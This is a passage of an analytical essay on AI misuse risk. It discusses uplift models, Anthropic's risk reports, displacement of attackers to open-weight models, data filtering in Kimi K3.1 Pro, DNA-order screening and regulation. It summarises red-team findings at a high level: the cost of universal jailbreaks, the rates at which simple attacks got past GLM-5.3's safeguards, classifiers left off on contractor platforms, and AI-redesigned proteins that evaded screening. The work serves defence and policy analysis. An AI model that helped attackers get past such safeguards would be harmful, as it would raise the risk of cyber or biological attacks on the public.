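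Many studies cannot provide even a starting point for *p*_none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with conventional tools. Uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as small samples and missing control groups. The paper recommends comparing the results of people using conventional tools, the AI system alone, and people using the AI system.

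Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, whereas the uplift model uses a difference. In the worked example, the unguarded system multiplies expected successes by 4.3 and the guarded one by 2.3. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. A study designed to that standard could miss the unguarded system's effect, even though that system adds a successful attack every two years. A ratio is useful for comparing trials that score different tasks, but a developer that wants to limit expected damage needs the difference.

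The uplift model also leaves out some ways AI could increase risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds estimates for several kinds of cyberattack and separates three effects of AI: attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, and they may reach larger or better-defended victims. The calculation by Clymer and colleagues includes only the first, because it assumes the same number of attempts and the same damage with and without AI. If the guarded system in the worked example raised attempts from 10 to 15, expected successes would rise to 0.525 a year and the uplift would be 0.375, nearly twice the original 0.20.

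### Shared jailbreaks and unrepresentative requests

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, which seems doubtful because attackers can share jailbreaks. But independence itself doesn't affect the average number of successes. Ten attempts, each with a 3.5% chance of success, produce 0.35 successes on average whether or not their outcomes are linked.

The harm is spread differently over time. If the attempts in the worked example are independent, the guarded system leaves about a 30% chance of at least one success in a year. The same average number of successes could instead come from a 3.5% chance that all ten attempts succeed together. Under a limit on expected damage, these situations count as equally bad, but hospitals and emergency services might manage one attack and be overwhelmed by ten.

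Sharing does raise the average if it makes evasion quicker for everyone. Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates throughout one year in five. If expected successes are 0.65 in that year and 0.35 in the others, the average is 0.41, and the uplift rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The developer can account for this effect by letting its testers use public jailbreaks, but only if testing continues long enough for such jailbreaks to appear.

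Another difficulty is that the uplift model assumes attackers send the guarded system the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. A real attacker might ask only for what they cannot find elsewhere. If 30 well-chosen requests gave as much help as the 75 in the example, the requests would take ten days. With 15 days of evasion, the attacker would then reach a 2% chance of success on day 25 instead of day 50.

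To make the test requests representative, Clymer and colleagues would give each stage of the route to harm the same share of requests as an attacker would, and check those shares against uplift studies. If some of the real questions are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can replace them with safer ones, but it then has to show that it trained its safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both. Otherwise the test could measure how well the safeguards protect information that attackers don't need.

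Clymer and colleagues concede most of this. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose inputs that overstate the risk. The developer should be especially careful when the conclusion depends on small details of the model.

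Cautious inputs are a reasonable remedy, but their effects multiply. A developer that doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added chance of success will overstate the uplift by a factor of eight. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

The model is more dependable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. In the worked example, the safeguards remove 60% of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both quantities cancel out. A developer can therefore use the model to choose between two filters even with little idea of how many attackers exist, but can't use the 60% figure alone to show that the remaining risk is below a limit set in deaths or dollars.

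### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers have been slow to connect their tests to risk in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for feeding red-team findings into its risk models. The company described using red-teamers to discover dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards, but did not describe how it would use their findings to revise its estimate of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Current tests concentrate on the model and often leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

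In its February 2026 report, Anthropic makes a real argument of this kind about the production of known chemical and biological weapons. It argues that its weaker models add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. For the stronger models it relies on safeguards, and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic states this conclusion in words, whereas the hypothetical developer compares a calculated amount of damage with a numerical limit.

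Anthropic assumes, as it did in 2025, that a novice would need help over weeks or months. It thinks the most likely route is a publicly known universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. In 2025 it predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. However, fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer than it had hoped.

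The worked example shows why the argument depends so much on the length of the project. Someone who needs 75 answers and can use three a day needs 25 days on which a jailbreak works. If one works on only one day in every five to ten, the project takes 125 to 250 days. At the same rates, someone who needs six answers could finish in 10 to 20 days, and someone who can use all six at once needs a jailbreak to work on only one day.

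Anthropic says it cannot judge confidently whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely to succeed than sustained assistance, and says its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests. But it is less confident in its safeguards if short conversations are enough. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks short conversations might be enough, because an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. This objection is serious because, if correct, it would undermine both the argument from jailbreak availability and the one-month response.

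The evidence that universal jailbreaks are rare comes partly from a bounty programme with more than 100 active participants a month and rewards of up to $45,000. Anthropic also pays specialists to look for jailbreaks on hidden parts of the internet. They had found no universal ones, but the company acknowledges that they may not have got into the places where people trade them. thezvi infers from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do. If so, results from the bounty programme alone could make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

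In the February argument, Anthropic also failed to consider the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, on which its biological classifiers were off. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of suspicious requests. The example safety case argues that safeguards will stay in place partly because outsiders are unlikely to remove them, but here Anthropic had turned them off itself.

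When Anthropic later searched the contractors' conversations with one of its models, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But in August the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said that other unknown gaps were now more likely. GovAI's recommendation to assess each major deployment separately, instead of each model once, addresses this kind of mistake.

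*AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), thezvi's blog post about the August report, says Anthropic argued more formally about misalignment than about chemical and biological weapons. But the report does give rough probabilities for new kinds of weapon, which the post summarises. For each group that might want one, Anthropic puts the chance of an attempt, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, at 1–10% each. It puts the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade.

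Multiplying the lowest figures gives one chance in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. Ten such groups would give a range of one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the totals thezvi reports. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, although each input on its own looks fairly modest. Thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and objects to treating the top of the range as a safe upper limit when the whole model may be wrong.

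Publishing the figures at least allows outsiders to dispute them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report, on the risks of automating research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that part. A similar review of the misuse argument could test whether novices need months of help and whether the list of deployments is complete. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports. When the August report came out, Constantin noted that the Trust had not done so.

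## Open-weight models, weaker competitors and defences outside AI companies

A developer's risk estimate covers its own model, but an attacker can choose any model. Someone who can't get past one company's filters can open an account with another company or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own computers. The operator of the biology platform that Anthropic banned switched to more permissive models for the requests Claude would refuse.

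### Displacement to other models

Criminologists call it "displacement" when crime moves elsewhere because one target has become harder. AI companies' safeguards differ enough to make moving worthwhile. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 per universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and found none for Fable 5. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple attacks on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In their simulated tests, the attacks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that safeguards on earlier open-weight models barely hindered its testers.

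The worked example from the uplift model shows how displacement can reduce the value of a safeguard. A 90-day attempt had an 8% chance of success with an unguarded system, 5% with a guarded one and 2% with no AI. If a competitor offers a weaker model without safeguards that gives a 6% chance, an attacker who knows this will use that model instead. The first company's safeguards then reduce the chance from 8% to 6%, not to 5%, and improving them further would prevent no more attacks because the attacker would already be using the competitor's model. If the competitor's model gives only a 4% chance, the attacker gains nothing by switching.

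The main limit on displacement is therefore that the alternative models are less capable. In tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working cyberattack. It still beat GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for such work in June 2026. Novice attackers may also pick a weaker model than they could have used, because they have trouble judging which model gives better answers.

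Price does little to stop anyone from switching models. One of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always get as far, but at these prices an attacker can afford many more attempts.

Displacement also makes it harder to say how much risk a company is responsible for. Many developers assess marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* defines as the risk a model adds beyond what is already within reach. In the example, a second unguarded model that also gave a 6% chance would add no marginal risk, since attackers already have one. Each developer could use the others' releases to justify its own, and no single release would look like the cause of the problem. If both companies added safeguards, however,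 attackers would lose the 6% option. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore also report the total risk.

### What disappears when weights are public

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the layers that a hosted model can have.

| Stage | Hosted model | Private copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Identity checks, filters, refusals | Refusals, which users can often train away, and any gaps left by filtering the training data |
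| Detection | Monitoring of messages, sessions and accounts | None by the developer |
| Response | Bans, repairs, withdrawal of the model | No account to ban, no repair that reaches existing copies, no recall |

The loss of detection also makes the remaining delay less useful. Nobody monitors a private copy of a model, so a refusal that delays the user by ten hours doesn't give anyone time to detect the misuse and respond, and it helps only if the user gives up.

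A developer that learns of a jailbreak in its open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and honest users may install it, but an attacker will keep the old file. Companies that host an open-weight model for customers can still put filters around it and ban users. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, offers them through its own apps as well as for download. It can monitor people who use the apps, but those with the most to hide have good reason to avoid them.

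Several benefits of open-weight models come from the developer's lack of control over them. AISI points out that organisations can run the models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that nobody can change or discontinue. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Tests before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can correct a mistaken judgement about a hosted model after release but can't reverse the decision to publish weights. Such tests may not be enough to justify that decision. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

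Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by hosting the model first. Moonshot did this for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest model. A longer period would give outside testers time to find problems while the company could still act on them, provided it was willing to cancel publication.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in a downloaded model, and Moonshot measured its effect. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both from training and kept the ordinary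 coding tasks.

The company then used an in-house test to measure how well two versions of the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version that had kept the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, or 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points.

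The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But an attacker can make up some of the difference by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the other version's results in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them.

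The result suggests that much of the skill needed to attack software comes from general programming ability. Removing more of that skill would probably make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for. Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is more specialised.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This principle is clear and other developers could adopt it, but the closed models have filters, monitoring and bans, while the open one does not. An open model can therefore be less capable than its closed rivals and still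 give an attacker more usable help than any of them. The limit on capability also rises whenever a closed model improves.

Displacement affects Moonshot too. An attacker who needs skills that K3.1 Pro lacks could instead download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's own count.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards can keep a new ability out of attackers' hands only until open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model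 appears.

The gap is longer for cyberattacks, where researchers have measured it most closely. In October, Lee and Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and put the gap at 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). AISI had estimated 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In a December test, AISI found that the gap had broadly held (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

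| Measurement | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model | 177 days |
| AISI, cyberattacks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Matches a closed model from June 2026 |
| Lee and Barry, cyberattacks, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
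| AISI, cyberattacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The measured gap between open models and the leading ones depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train models on material that resembles public questions, so public tests probably make the gap look smaller than it is. AISI's simulated networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. But its July testers made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so an attacker who did might narrow the gap.

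Results for cyberattacks don't necessarily apply to biology. When OpenAI was preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Safeguards on closed models provide little protection if a freely available model can supply nearly the same knowledge.

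A lag of several months helps only if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made comparable abilities available to everyone by September. The selected organisations therefore had about five months to repair what they found, which is the kind of adaptation buffer Toner describes.

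A security fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Many criminals could afford that and wouldn't need access to a closed model, so software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

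### Screening DNA orders

Some defences work no matter which model an attacker used, because they protect a later step. A person who wants to physically make a biological design usually needs DNA, and companies that make DNA can use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. However, AI protein-design tools can produce altered versions of a dangerous protein that the software may not recognise.

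*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of four screening programs by a team led from Microsoft. The team used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through the programs, which initially could not detect the redesigned versions reliably. After the researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch, the patched programs detected, on average, 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

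The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. The 97% also applies only to designs that a prediction method rated as likely to work. Even so, the team found a weakness, repaired it and measured again, as in good red-teaming of an AI model.

The researchers confidentially told screening providers and government bodies about the weakness, and published only after a patch was available. Esvelt had recommended keeping a weakness private until a fix exists. The paper leaves out the most sensitive data and methods. Researchers who need them can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks applicants and gives different levels of access depending on how sensitive the material is.

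A patch to screening software can protect against every user of a design tool, including people with private copies that no AI company can control. It works only at companies that screen their orders and install the update, and further patches will be needed as design tools improve. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) still warned that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening and that no single measure would close the gap. The Commission wants the US government to share information about biological threats with AI companies, because developers cannot build effective safeguards without knowing what to guard against. It also wants federal departments to have access to advanced commercial models.

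### RAND's nine measures

RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed a wider set of defences in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategy has nine measures meant to prevent a large AI-assisted biological attack. They would limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to weapon materials, look for signs of misuse and deter people from attempting an attack.

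The strategy resembles Esvelt's delay and detection stages, but it extends the controls on information to biological AI tools and datasets. This extension would be one of its more burdensome parts, because some current medical advances rely on the same tools and data. Like Esvelt, RAND treats preparation for an outbreak as a deterrent.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) also describes a plan with nine layers. It makes much the same distinction as Esvelt between lone attackers, whom denial may stop, and states, which other governments mostly have to deter. An AI company's refusals and bans belong to the part of the plan aimed at individuals and small groups.

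*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper in RAND's external publication series, tried to rank such measures by feasibility and likely impact, and chose seven priorities. Removing dangerous knowledge from models, filtering requests to biological design tools and paying for reports of weaknesses all depend largely on AI developers. Enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, better surveillance for outbreaks and methods for tracing an attack to its source do not. The paper also recommends checking the digital records behind a design before making the DNA, which would connect the two groups of measures. A design from a private copy of an open-weight model might arrive without trustworthy records, and a DNA company could treat that as a reason to ask questions.

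### Access limits and resilience

People who agree that layered defences are necessary disagree about what to prioritise. Some want strict limits on who can use the most capable models. Others would focus first on physical chokepoints, such as DNA screening, and on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

The case for access limits is that a release cannot be undone and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. An attacker also needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect all of them. In an early poll, experts leaned towards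 the view that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Governments may also be moving towards access limits. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities.

One argument against limits is that they also exclude defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Participants in restricted programmes, such as the one for Mythos Preview, find many flaws, but a small company outside the programme can't use the model to examine software that only it runs.

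Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also gives examples of users outside security. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These uses are good reasons to reject a general ban on open weights, which Mozilla says the US government considered and declined. They are weaker reasons to oppose limits on the few most capable models, because a model that fits on a phone would fall well below any sensible threshold.

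In biology, the argument for resilience is that the knowledge will spread whatever AI companies do. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, addresses a world in which AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation give new actors abilities that once required a state programme. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Limits that keep public health researchers from using the best models would delay those solutions.

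Much of the disagreement is about time. For a weakness that defenders can repair,

time exposed = time defenders need − head start

If a hospital needs 12 months to replace a vulnerable system and access limits give it a 5-month head start, it is exposed for 7 months. Extending the limits by 3 months or finishing the replacement 3 months sooner would cut that to 4 months. The formula favours access limits when defenders or the makers of their software have access to the restricted model. If exclusion means the hospital learns of the weakness only when attackers get the model, it has no head start and is exposed for the full 12 months, rather than the 7 the formula gives.

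Physical chokepoints can't replace access limits everywhere. A cyberattack needs no special materials, so there is no order for a supplier to check. Even in biology, the two protections stop more attackers together than either does alone. Suppose safeguards on AI models stop 80% of attackers from getting the help they need, and DNA screening independently stops 90% of the rest, so that 2% get past both. If a capable open-weight model made the safeguards useless, 10% would get through. If the safeguards worked but there were no screening, 20% would. The 2025 screening test is a reason to doubt that the layers are fully independent, because AI tools can also help an attacker get past DNA screening.

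The evidence supports building the physical and public health defences however the dispute over access ends, because they don't depend on every AI developer's cooperation. The case for access limits is strongest for abilities that are new, could cause severe harm and aren't yet available elsewhere. It weakens as open models catch up, because attackers can switch to those models while the limits still burden defenders.

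### Legal duties to test safeguards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover this class, so developers who publish the weights must still do all this. The Act sets no pass mark for the tests, such as a minimum number of hours it must take experts to find a jailbreak.

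The United States has no comparable federal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk before release. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework did not yet cover open models.
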